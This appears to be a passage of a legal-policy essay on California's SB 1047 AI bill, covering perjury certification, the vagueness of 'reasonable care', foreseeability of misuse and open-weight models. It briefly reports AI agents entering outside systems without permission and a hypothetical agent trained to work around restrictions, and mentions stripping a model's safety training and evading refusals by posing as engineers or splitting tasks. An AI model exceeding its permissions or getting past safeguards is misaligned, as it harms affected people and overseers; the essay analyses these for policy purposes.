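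The July text required a senior officer to certify the developer's compliance under penalty of perjury. The certification had much the same contents as the statement of compliance that later replaced it, including the two risk assessments. Only developers of covered models had to file one, so the founder of a startup whose models fell below the thresholds would not have had to sign it.

To convict someone of perjury in California, prosecutors must prove that the person knew the statement was false and intended to state something false, according to the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury* (2025). The false information must also be material, and one witness's contradicting testimony is not enough to prove that it was false, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*.

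Y Combinator's scenario, an honest failure to foresee misuse, is far from this. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* went further, suggesting that prosecutors might investigate a developer for perjury after a criminal used its model to write a phishing email. A customer's later crime does not show that an officer lied earlier, and an ordinary phishing email would fall far short of a critical harm.

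One part of the jury instruction gives the critics some support. A person who states something as true without qualification, while not knowing whether it is true, is in the same position as someone who knows it is false. An officer who certified without qualification that a model complied, without checking, would therefore have taken a real risk. Andrew Ng asked in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* how a team could swear that its protections were "appropriate" when leading researchers disagreed about what would be. An officer could have handled this risk by describing the tests, stating the uncertainty and giving an honest opinion. This is less alarming than what Y Combinator described, but it would have meant paying a lawyer to word the statement.

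Andreessen Horowitz based its August argument on this difficulty, saying that officers might face charges for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". This was unlikely, because the certification concerned harms that a model might *reasonably* cause, and an officer who honestly judged a danger too remote to mention would not be lying. Brookings thought perjury cases were rare but also reported a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company. Even a low risk of prosecution can worry the person who has to sign, especially when perjury carries a sentence of up to four years.

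The firm also objected that software developers had never had to swear to the risks of products "even before those products are made commercially available". The July text did not require that either, since the first certification was due within 30 days after a model's release. The yearly certifications applied only while the model remained in use or available.

The firm's stronger argument was that lawyers would pad the statements with remote dangers, and some research supported it. The firm cited work on financial reporting in which, beyond a certain amount of disclosure, more disclosure went with worse decisions by analysts. State officials reading a few reports on AI models are in a different position from stock market analysts, but the incentive to pad a risk statement is well known. That incentive remained after the threat of prison was removed, because the enrolled text still required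 a senior officer to sign the same two risk assessments.

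## Was "reasonable care" too vague to follow?

SB 1047's opponents argued that AI developers could not be certain in advance what "reasonable care" required, yet company officers would sign statements of compliance with a duty nobody could define exactly. Developers would be like drivers who are told to take reasonable care but given no speed limit, and who find out for certain whether they complied only after a crash, a lawsuit and a verdict.

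The full objection starts with the bill's text, which left its most important terms undefined. Developers could not rely on science to define them, because researchers had not agreed on how to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or on how much risk was acceptable at release. A jury might answer these questions only after a disaster had shown which danger was real. The test that would have caught it would then look obvious, even if the developer had good reasons to run others. Fearing this, developers might spend heavily on precautions of little value or give up on useful models. The Constitution also requires laws to give fair notice of what they forbid, so a court might strike the duty down.

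### Which complaints survived the August amendments

Andreessen Horowitz made much of the vagueness argument in its August 2 letter, when the standard was still "reasonable assurance". The firm noted that the bill said the phrase did not mean certainty but did not explain it further. A developer who was 60% sure and one who was 99% sure could both have claimed to qualify. The criticism was sound, but it no longer applied after the standard changed to reasonable care.

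The firm also attacked the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, which relied on undefined words such as "outputs", "influence" and "environments". It feared that the bill might cover ordinary software. This was unlikely, because the safety duties applied only to models above the bill's thresholds for computing power and cost, and ordinary software falls far below them.

Two of the letter's complaints apply equally to the final text. The firm argued that companies and their auditors had no standard metrics or benchmarks for AI safety. It also argued that uncertainty would deter developers in the short term, which it considered the most critical period for AI, although lawsuits might eventually clarify the law. The final text also had loose wording that the letter did not mention, such as the catch-all duty to implement "other appropriate measures".

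### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the required conduct in advance, from standards, which state a general aim and leave courts to apply it to the facts. Much of SB 1047 consisted of clear rules, such as the yearly audit and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The objection that the bill was vague concerns the part that left developers to judge how much testing and which safeguards were enough.

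Supporters replied that courts had long experience with this kind of judgment. Brookings pointed out that reasonable care, unlike reasonable assurance, has "hundreds of years of legal precedents" behind it. Under those precedents, courts can ask how likely the harm was, how bad it would have been and what it would have cost to prevent. But the precedents do not establish whether a particular set of tests was enough for a particular model. Brookings acknowledged that developers find it hard to discover everything a model can do and that best practices were still developing.

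The four considerations in the enrolled bill would have helped more. Two of them, whether a developer followed its own protocol and how rigorously it investigated and documented the risks, are things a company can largely control and check before anything goes wrong. Records from that time would also have given the developer some protection against hindsight by showing what it knew and why it chose its tests. A developer could still have lost after doing well on all four, because a court would not have had to treat them as conclusive.

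Standards also age better than rules. If California had written a list of required tests into law in 2024, developers might still have been running them years later, whether or not they measured anything useful. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many legal thresholds for AI models predate "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from further training after the initial run. Those thresholds would have missed some reasoning models that were plainly among the most advanced. SB 1047's own threshold of 10^26 operations was also a fixed number, whereas a duty of reasonable care can cover new techniques without an amendment.

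That flexibility gives developers less notice of what the law requires. Official guidance can help, and the bill provided for some, but Andreessen Horowitz objected to guidance too. It warned that courts often treat nonbinding guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable, so a developer of open models might be sued for departing from them. The concern that officials could make law informally is fair, but courts' use of guidelines as evidence would also have made the duty of care easier to follow. Drafters in the US Senate also left "reasonable" undefined in a September 2026 bill.

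### Ball's case against negligence suits

Ball, a critic of the bill, thought courts could handle many everyday injuries involving AI reasonably well, because they can adapt the law as cases arise. But he doubted that lawsuits over customers' misuse were a good way to govern the development of the most advanced models.

Under such a system, the first important safety standards would come from judges and juries "with no particular expertise on the topic". Those standards would depend on the facts of whichever case reached trial first. Most suits end in dismissal or settlement, so developers could wait years for a useful precedent. Ball thought that a single bad ruling could set American AI companies back by much more than a month while they were competing with China.

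He also expected plaintiffs to sue whoever had the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone deployed Manus carelessly and it hurt people, Anthropic would be the easiest target in an American court, even if it had contributed little to the harm.

This argument has some historical support. American courts expanded liability in the mid-20th century, and by the 1980s vaccine makers, day-care providers and many others could not afford insurance or get it at all. Ball blamed the uncertainty of the liability system. However, the expansion included strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be held liable even if it was careful, so the insurance crisis is not clean evidence against a duty of reasonable care.

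Ball's comparison with telephone and electricity companies is less persuasive. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball wanted similar protection for AI developers because their technology will have as many uses. But as he noted, many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. The comparison therefore supports replacing lawsuits with regulation, and most of SB 1047's industry opponents did not want regulation from California either.

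Some of the criticism also does not apply well to SB 1047. Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, so it would not have encouraged private plaintiffs to look for the richest defendant. The bill covered harm from models acting with little human oversight, and Ball agreed that a developer should face liability if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. His point about expertise applies to the bill, since a court would still have made the final decision about what was reasonable.

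Ball proposed that the government license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer could not be sued in tort for its users' misuse unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government found one of these bodies negligent, it could revoke the body's license, and every developer the body had certified would lose its protection.

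This would give developers an answer before any harm occurred, which is its main advantage over SB 1047. Some vagueness would remain, because courts would still have to decide what counted as gross negligence, and the private bodies would start with the same shortage of agreed tests. Ball also described a milder version, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. California could have added that presumption to SB 1047 and kept the duty of care.

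### What uncertainty does to spending on safety

Opponents assumed that a vague duty would make developers too cautious. Calfee and Craswell's working paper *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) shows mathematically that uncertainty about a legal standard can lead people to take too much care or too little. Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) analyzes how such uncertainty affects deterrence.

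Suppose a developer can spend $10 million, $20 million or $24 million on safety, and the expected harm to others (the possible damage multiplied by its probability) is then $30 million, $12 million or $10.5 million, respectively. Spending $20 million is best for society because it minimizes the combined cost of care and expected harm. If everyone knew that courts required exactly $20 million of care, the developer would spend that amount, since spending less would expose it to liability and spending more would gain it nothing.

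Now suppose the developer does not know how much care a court will require, only how likely it is to lose at each level of spending. If it loses, it pays for all the harm. The last two columns show its spending on care plus the damages it can expect to pay.

| Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if its chance of liability is 90%, 50% or 10% | Developer's cost if its chance of liability is 30%, 25% or 20% |
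|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $30 million | $40 million | $37 million | **$19 million** |
| $20 million | $12 million | **$32 million** | $26 million | $23 million |
| $24 million | $10.5 million | $34.5 million | **$25.05 million** | $26.1 million |

If the chances of liability are 90%, 50% and 10%, the developer spends $24 million, which is too much because the last $4 million prevents only $1.5 million of expected harm. The developer still spends it because cutting the chance of liability from 50% to 10% saves $4.95 million in expected damages.

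If the chances of being held liable are 30%, 25% and 20%, the developer spends only $10 million. Another $10 million would prevent $18 million of expected harm, but the developer would save just $6 million, because it would probably escape liability either way.

The working paper expresses this more generally. Let *x* be the amount of risk a company takes, B(*x*) its benefit from taking that risk, L(*x*) the expected harm to others and F(*x*) the chance that a court holds it liable. The company maximizes B(*x*) − F(*x*)L(*x*), while society would want it to maximize B(*x*) − L(*x*). If *x*\* is the best level of risk for society, a company at that level gains or loses from taking slightly more risk according to the sign of

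[1 − F(*x*\*)] L′(*x*\*) − F′(*x*\*) L(*x*\*)

where the prime marks mean the rate of increase. The first part is the share of the added harm that the company does not expect to pay for, which tempts it to take more risk. The second part is the cost of becoming more likely to lose in court and pay for all the harm, which pushes it toward caution. If the result is positive, the company takes too little care. If it is negative, the company takes too much.

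Calfee and Craswell showed that uncertainty about the legal standard may lead companies to take too much care, even when a court is as likely to set the standard too low as too high. Companies that dislike risk lean further toward caution. But in a version of their model where a losing company pays only for the additional harm its carelessness caused, uncertainty can lead only to too little care.

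The model shows a tension in the case against SB 1047. If courts were so inexpert that their verdicts barely depended on a developer's care, extra care would do little to protect the developer from liability. If the chance of liability were 50% at every level of spending, the developer in the example would spend $10 million. Developers would be too cautious only if courts rewarded care, at least roughly. Opponents could answer that a developer facing arbitrary verdicts might not build the AI model at all, a choice the example leaves out.

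It is hard to say whether SB 1047 would have pushed developers toward too much care or too little. According to the paper, too little care is most likely when the best level of care reduces the risk of an accident almost to zero, as it presumably would for a catastrophe. But the bill's four considerations would have tied liability more closely to the quality of a developer's work, which encourages care. Lawmakers can correct for uncertainty by changing the damages or by raising or lowering the standard, though they would have to guess by how much.

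Companies have good reason to dislike uncertainty in either case. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov explained that uncertainty makes trouble with a regulator more likely, and that small changes in a company's precautions recover little of the loss. They were therefore not surprised that large companies lobby for clear rules even when vague ones would be more favorable. A developer troubled mainly by vagueness might have asked California for a stricter but clearer rule. Andreessen Horowitz proposed no rule at all, so it probably had bigger objections than vagueness.

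### Can courts now look to industry practice?

Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what others in the same business do. In 2024 they would have had few industry practices to use as a comparison. Since then, more developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will use. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to write such a framework and, in many cases, to bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

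Ball predicted that leading companies' practices would become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. That benchmark might include the safeguards he listed as worthwhile: protecting models against users who try to get around their restrictions, monitoring for illicit requests, publishing test results and letting the government test models before release.

These practices give courts a usable minimum standard. If a developer released a frontier model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, a court could fairly easily find that the developer had fallen below industry custom. A court would have a harder time judging a developer that ran the usual tests, got an ambiguous result and released the model anyway. Published frameworks help less in that case, because it is easier to agree to run a test than to agree on what result should stop a release.

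Outside audits have a similar limit. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own protocol, and a series of published audits would show courts what careful companies do. But without agreed benchmarks, the auditor will find it much harder to judge whether the protocol was good enough.

Following industry custom also does not settle whether a company took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tugs had such radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This matters for frontier AI because a handful of companies largely set the custom and can also weaken it. A developer that matched its rivals would have had a good defense under SB 1047, though not a guaranteed one.

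### Vagueness challenges in court

The constitutional argument rests on a principle that Andreessen Horowitz quoted from the US Supreme Court, that laws "must give fair notice of conduct that is forbidden or required". Clear laws also limit officials' freedom to choose whom to punish. The firm cited three vagueness cases, but one concerned the definition of crimes and another the registration of political committees. Courts are stricter about vagueness when people risk prison or when a law might deter them from speaking. SB 1047 regulated safety practices, and its final version no longer had a criminal penalty, so the cases gave less support to the argument against that version.

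Courts ruled both for and against state technology laws in 2026. On January 30, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a Hawaii law on deceptive election media, including AI-generated deepfakes. The law banned distributing such material "in reckless disregard of the risk of harming" a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Legal Insurrection reported that the judge called the law "unconstitutionally vague" and that violators had faced fines and prison. Opponents of SB 1047 could note that it also depended on a judgment about risk, though the Hawaii law punished political speech, which the Constitution protects especially strongly.

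In March, a federal appeals court found that California's law on the design of online services for children was probably too vague in its challenged restrictions on using data and its ban on manipulative designs known as dark patterns, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). This is not an AI law, but the decision shows that vagueness challenges can succeed against rules for technology companies even outside elections.

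Eight days earlier, a federal judge in California had rejected xAI's request to block a state law that requires AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. xAI complained that companies could not know what else to include, because the law listed twelve topics but did not limit the summary to them. Judge Jesus Bernal replied that a law can be clear enough without any list of factors, so a non-exhaustive list was probably sufficient, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

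That reasoning would have helped California defend SB 1047, whose list of four considerations was also incomplete. But the ruling was preliminary and concerned a disclosure law, and the judge left open the possibility that later evidence might change the result. The case was before the federal appeals court in July, when Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) described a brief the institute had filed in support of transparency.

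Colorado's 2024 AI law offered a closer test because it required developers of "high-risk" systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. xAI sued in April 2026 and argued, among other things, that the law was too vague. The Mealey's article *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* quotes three undefined terms from the complaint, "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination", but not "reasonable care".

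The court did not rule on the question. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on April 27 at the request of both sides and the US Justice Department. According to PulseAugur's *Colorado's AI Law Blocked by Federal Judge Amid xAI Lawsuit*, Colorado has since passed a law that requires only disclosure and takes effect in January 2027. If so, the case is unlikely to settle whether a state can require AI developers to take reasonable care without defining it.

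## Can a developer foresee how others will misuse its model?

Even a clear standard of care would be unfair if developers could not foresee the danger. Fei-Fei Li raised this objection in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, which Fortune published on August 6, 2024, nine days before Wiener announced the August amendments. She wrote that developers cannot "predict every possible use of their model", yet the bill would hold the original developer liable along with the person who misused it. She expected this liability to make developers pull back.

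Andrew Ng had made a related argument against an earlier version of the bill in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad*. Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor manufacturers were liable for every harmful use, the manufacturers would close down or make motors too weak to be useful, and people would lose blenders and dialysis machines as well as bombs. Ng therefore wanted to regulate applications, such as a medical product built on a model, rather than the general technology. The Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) later objected similarly that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

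Other opponents said the bill demanded proof of safety that nobody could give. Brookings reported that the Caltech researchers called the required confidence "virtually impossible". The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), sent in June, objected that developers would have to guarantee, "even before training begins", that nobody could misuse a model. After the August amendments, the coalition letter from NetChoice and others quoted eight members of Congress who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do". The members also said that certifying outcomes could intrude on users' privacy.

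These arguments leave a developer with a hard choice between weakening its model for everyone, watching its customers closely, and accepting some responsibility for strangers' crimes. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a power company's software is useful to the company's engineers and to someone attacking it. The attacker can pose as an engineer, or split the work into requests that look harmless individually.

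### What negligence law means by "foreseeable"

Under negligence law, a defendant is liable only if the injury was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness (Abungu, 2026). Abungu sees a difficulty in applying this rule to AI, since systems that find solutions nobody thought of may also cause harm in ways nobody explicitly foresaw.

But the law does not usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the area. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable. The station could have foreseen that a race on public roads might kill someone, even though it could not have known which listeners would crash or where.

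Foreseeability is closely tied to proximate cause, the rule that the link between carelessness and harm must be close enough for liability to be fair. Another person's later act can break that link, and a deliberate crime is especially likely to do so. But a crime generally does not break the link if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If a hotel gives a stranger the key to a guest's room and the stranger steals from the guest, the theft does not relieve the hotel of liability.

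How courts would apply this to AI is uncertain. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024), many of the risks are new and have never materialized, which may count against foreseeability. Courts may also refuse to hold a company liable for enabling someone else's crime, even a foreseeable one, and states already differ on this for guns. A careless developer whose model caused damage in many states could face a long series of expensive lawsuits with different results.

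SB 1047 would have covered harms that a model "materially enabled", so a stranger's crime would not have automatically excused the developer in California. But the developer could still have disputed causation when the attorney general sought penalties, because most penalties depended on a violation that "causes" death, injury or damage. After a blackout, for example, the developer could have argued that the criminal caused it and the missing safeguard did not.

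### How much did the bill ask developers to predict?

SB 1047 would have required developers to foresee much less than Li suggested. They would have had to test for critical harms, but not predict whether a student would cheat with the model or a company would build a biased hiring tool. Li complained in the same article that the bill left out bias and deepfakes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it made developers responsible for every use.

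The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, told Fei-Fei Li in an open letter that her account did not match his understanding of the bill (*Dear Fei-Fei*). Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to the members of Congress in more detail in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi accepted that models behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm, and wrote that the bill therefore required only reasonable care in testing and precautions.

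The objection about proof fails for the same reason. Under the final text, as Zvi put it, "No one ever has to 'prove' anything".

Li's objection has some force against the bill's last category, "other grave harms" of comparable severity. A developer cannot design a test for a disaster that nobody has described, as it can for help with a cyberattack. The duty to plan before training raises a similar problem, because the model does not exist yet and may turn out more capable than expected. The bill dealt with this by requiring a testing procedure before training and an assessment of the actual model before release, so developers would have had to plan for unexpected capabilities but not predict them.

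### Who is in the best position to prevent misuse?

Ng's comparison with motors leaves out what a developer can do after a sale. A manufacturer has no further contact with a motor it has sold, but when a company runs a model on its own servers, every request passes through its systems. The company can train the model to refuse some requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. The comparison also implies that the manufacturer would be liable for any harmful use, however careful it had been, but SB 1047's final text did not impose that rule on developers.

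Ball criticizes the bill but concludes that only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for safeguards such as monitoring for illicit requests. He does not oppose rules on how people use AI, but he considers them insufficient alone and warns that they too can easily become onerous. A rule for every hospital, bank and school that uses a model could cost far more in total than safety tests at a few laboratories.

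Almost two years after Li's article, advocates were still basing their case for liability on who can prevent the harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI-risk advocacy group, published a model bill in July that would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The institute justifies this on the grounds that developers can test the underlying model, safeguard it and avoid foreseeable harms. The proposal goes further than SB 1047, since product liability can be strict.

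Ng's argument is stronger when the danger comes from where the model is used. An electricity company that connects a model to its control room knows which switches the model can reach and what happens if it makes a mistake, while the developer may know neither. A sensible law would place duties on both companies, and SB 1047 did not prevent California from also regulating the electricity company.

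### A model helps attack a power grid

Suppose a man with little technical skill uses a model hosted on its developer's servers to plan a cyberattack that blacks out a city and causes $800 million in damage. The model is above the bill's thresholds, and the attack happens after the bill takes effect. The attorney general sues the developer.

The developer knew that its model could write software, that criminals and hostile governments attack infrastructure, and that people lie to get around safeguards, though it did not know the man or which electricity company he would choose. The law listed this kind of attack as a critical harm. Under the approach in *Weirum*, a court could easily find that the general danger was foreseeable, and the case would then depend on what the developer did about it.

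A careful developer could have built a practice network with the kind of control software that electricity companies use and asked the model to break in. It could also have hired specialists to pose as engineers, split up the task and try other ways around the safeguards. If the model broke in and the testers easily got past its refusals, releasing it without better protection would look careless. If the model failed repeatedly under serious testing, the developer would have a good defense even though the attack later succeeded. An attorney general's case would be hardest to predict if the model had completed some steps of the attack but not others.

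The court would then have had to decide what the model added. For cyberattacks, the bill required that a model either conduct the attack or give "precise instructions" for it, so a general explanation of how power grids work would not have been enough. The attorney general might have tried to avoid this limit by using the bill's category of other grave harms, but a court would have had reason to be skeptical because lawmakers had written a specific rule for cyberattacks.

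The bill does not define "materially enabled". The essay *My takes on SB 1047*, whose author supported the bill and checked some legal points with a law professor, interprets it to mean that the harm would not have happened without the model. Suppose the man would otherwise have had to hire specialists for $1 million. On this reading, a model that halved that cost would probably not have materially enabled the attack, because a determined attacker would have paid the full price, but a model that cut it a hundredfold, to $10,000, probably would have. These figures are one supporter's guess at where a court would draw the line.

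| What the model did | What it added | Likely treatment under the enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Summarized a published warning about a flaw in control software | Saved the attacker some reading | Probably not a critical harm |
| Turned the warning into a working attack with step-by-step instructions | Supplied skill the attacker lacked | Probably a critical harm; liability depends on the developer's care |
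| Found an unknown flaw and broke in by itself | Carried out the attack | A critical harm; liability depends on the developer's care |

### When is dangerous information already public?

The middle case in the table is the hardest, because the warning about the flaw was public but the working attack was not. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. Readers of *My takes on SB 1047* disagreed about what this meant. One thought that an ordinary person in law knows very little, so a developer might be liable for repeating material that any specialist could find. Another gave a reading that fits the words better, that the test was whether an ordinary person could get the information, whatever that person already knew.

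A commenter on Zvi's guide worried that the exclusion would protect little in cybersecurity, since ordinary people are not good at writing viruses. That is a fair description of the exclusion, but it is also a reason to have it, because a model that writes a virus for someone who could neither write nor find one has contributed something that was not public.

The exclusion could also have grown without any vote in the legislature, a less obvious weakness. It applied to information that ordinary people could already get from any source "other than a covered model", which would include AI models that cost less than $100 million to train. Ball estimated that any expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. As cheaper models became able to write the same attack code, developers of covered models could have argued that the code was already accessible to ordinary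 people. They could not have argued this if the code was available only from rivals' covered models, or if a model carried out the attack itself.

California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, closes most of this gap. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes information available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. Another company's chatbot therefore does not count as a public source. The law also does not refer to an ordinary person, so a developer can point to a specialist journal that contains much the same instructions. SB 53 makes foreseeability part of its definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to a "foreseeable and material risk".

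### What can safety tests predict?

Opponents and supporters disagreed in 2024 about whether the tests were good enough for a legal duty. House Science Committee Democrats wrote on August 19 that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped". Three weeks later, current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a statement saying it was "feasible and appropriate" to test whether the most powerful models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Both claims can be true, because a test may be worth running even if nobody has agreed on how to interpret every result.

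In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers give a model a task relevant to a serious crime, such as breaking into a practice network, and measure how far it gets. Success shows that the model can do the task, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have found the best way to use the model.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections to keep it from helping people make weapons. The company's tests had not shown that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that the model did. A developer in that position can foresee the danger well enough to take precautions, even though it cannot say how likely the danger is.

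Models can also become more dangerous after testing. Gandhi cited a study in which researchers modified GPT-4 so that it could do basic web hacking. Someone may give a model new tools, train it further or find a better way to divide a task among several copies. SB 1047 required developers to consider such changes and reevaluate their models' capabilities and safeguards every year. If Ball's estimate is right, computing for an attack that cost $100,000 at release might cost about $10,000 by the first yearly review, and many more people could afford it.

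*My takes on SB 1047* argues that a developer would not be liable if it tested its model thoroughly and an unforeseeable technique later made the model dangerous. That seems right for the original decision to release the model. But a company that still ran the model on its own servers would have had to respond once it learned of the technique, and could not have relied on its original tests indefinitely.

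Tests of safeguards also have a statistical limit. Suppose specialists make 1,000 independent attempts to get help with a grid attack and the model refuses every time. If the chance that the safeguards fail on each attempt is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1000. This stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 0.3%, so a perfect score is compatible with roughly three safeguard failures per 1,000 attempts. If people later made 100,000 similar attempts, up to about 300 could succeed. This calculation is optimistic because real attackers learn from failed attempts and share what works. Ng cited research by Anthropic staff on a way around safeguards that is hard to defend against.

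Li was right that developers cannot foresee how many people will want to attack a power grid or which of them will succeed. Even a perfect test of a model would not predict this. But developers can still decide that a model able to black out a city should have strong safeguards, just as the operators of a chemical plant can lock up its explosives without knowing who might steal them.

NetChoice and the other groups in its coalition made a different argument, citing research that concluded language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and so pose no existential threat. Even if correct, that conclusion does not address misuse, because the man in the power-grid example needs a model that already has enough knowledge to help him, whether or not it can learn more on its own.

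### What if nobody is misusing the model?

Li and Ng both pictured a person using a neutral tool for a bad purpose. But AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may do harm that no user intended. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had entered outside computer systems without permission during tests or other assigned work. In such cases there may be no criminal user whose decision could break the causal chain between the developer's carelessness and the harm.

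SB 1047 covered this by counting severe damage from models acting with limited human oversight as a critical harm. An agent that blacked out a city while carrying out an ordinary task could have caused such a harm even if its user intended no damage. The disclosed incidents were far smaller, but they make it harder for any developer to claim in future that it could not have foreseen an agent exceeding its permissions, even if it could not have predicted how.

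A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for agents, describes California's recent laws as a move away from the "fiction" that autonomous action breaks the chain of accountability.

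The same paper warns against attributing every harm an agent causes to a single party. A user might give an agent passwords it did not need, and a developer might have trained it to keep going when it met a restriction. If the agent then damaged a power grid, a court would have to divide responsibility between them. The developer would have a weak claim that it could not have foreseen the behavior if its own pre-release tests had shown the agent working around restrictions.

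## Would the bill have stopped the release of open-weight models?

SB 1047 did not ban open-weight models, and the final text did not require developers to be able to switch off copies that other people had downloaded. But a court could have found it unreasonable to release a dangerous model whose safeguards anyone could remove. Opponents expected companies to stop publishing their largest models to avoid that risk.

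A duty of care is especially hard to apply to open-weight models because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its means of preventing misuse. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot monitor how people use these copies, cut off users who misuse them, or recall them if it later discovers a danger.

Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) describes removing the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that OpenAI's guidance implied a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, which are short fragments of text. The committee compared this with leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, 65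 million times as many. The bill made the original developer responsible for copies fine-tuned on far more than 200,000 tokens, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of those copies.

### What opponents wanted to protect

Meta had the most at stake. Users had downloaded Llama 3 about 20 million times by August 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times. In its June letter, quoted by the Washington Examiner, Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, predicted that liability for other people's misuse would end the distribution of open AI platforms.

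Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes the commercial and public reasons that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave for openness. Meta had saved billions of dollars after publishing its data center designs because suppliers standardized on them, and it hoped outsiders would improve its models. Zuckerberg also argued that open models keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, thought open models could increase competition.

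Li asked how universities would train computer scientists without access to suitable models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to Wiener that openness lets researchers and regulators check a model's risks for themselves. Openness can also help security, because defenders can use a model to find flaws just as attackers can.

Most of these benefits came from models that the bill would not have covered, and the dispute was about the next generation of open models. Understanding AI pointed out that training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the bill's threshold.

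### The shutdown clause, version by version

Much of the early anger was about the bill's "kill switch". Every version required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but lawmakers redefined that term several times.

| Version | What the developer had to be able to shut down | Copies other people had downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | The model and "all copies and derivative models" on computers held by "a person" | Covered on a literal reading |
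| June 5 | Copies on computers held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster, except those under standard licenses | Not covered, but the wording was hard to follow |
| June 20 and July 3 | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled | Unclear |
| Enrolled | Training, and models and derivatives the developer controlled | Not covered |

The critics were right to object to the April text. It defined "person" to include any individual or company, so a developer might have needed to shut down copies on strangers' computers. Developers could claim an exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, but they had to account for capabilities that other people might add later. At a town hall covered by Transformer, Wiener promised to clarify the clause.

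The June 5 amendment clumsily exempted open models from the shutdown clause. It excluded models under a license "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated, which describes terms that anyone can accept by downloading a file. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this wording was unnecessarily difficult to interpret. Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought the clause no longer threatened open models at all. He also considered the exemption a real loss for safety, because the clause was supposed to prevent models that nobody can shut down.

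Two weeks later the Assembly committee simplified the definition, but made it ambiguous again by no longer limiting "a covered model" to copies under the developer's control. The committee told open-source developers that they could "rest easy". Andreessen Horowitz replied on August 2 that the text still applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer controlled it.

The firm was right about the wording, but a court might still have exempted downloaded copies, because the same text counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative and the committee had stated its intention in writing. A company about to publish a model that had cost $100 million or more would still have wanted a firmer assurance. Li's article, published four days later, presented the worst reading of the clause as a certainty.

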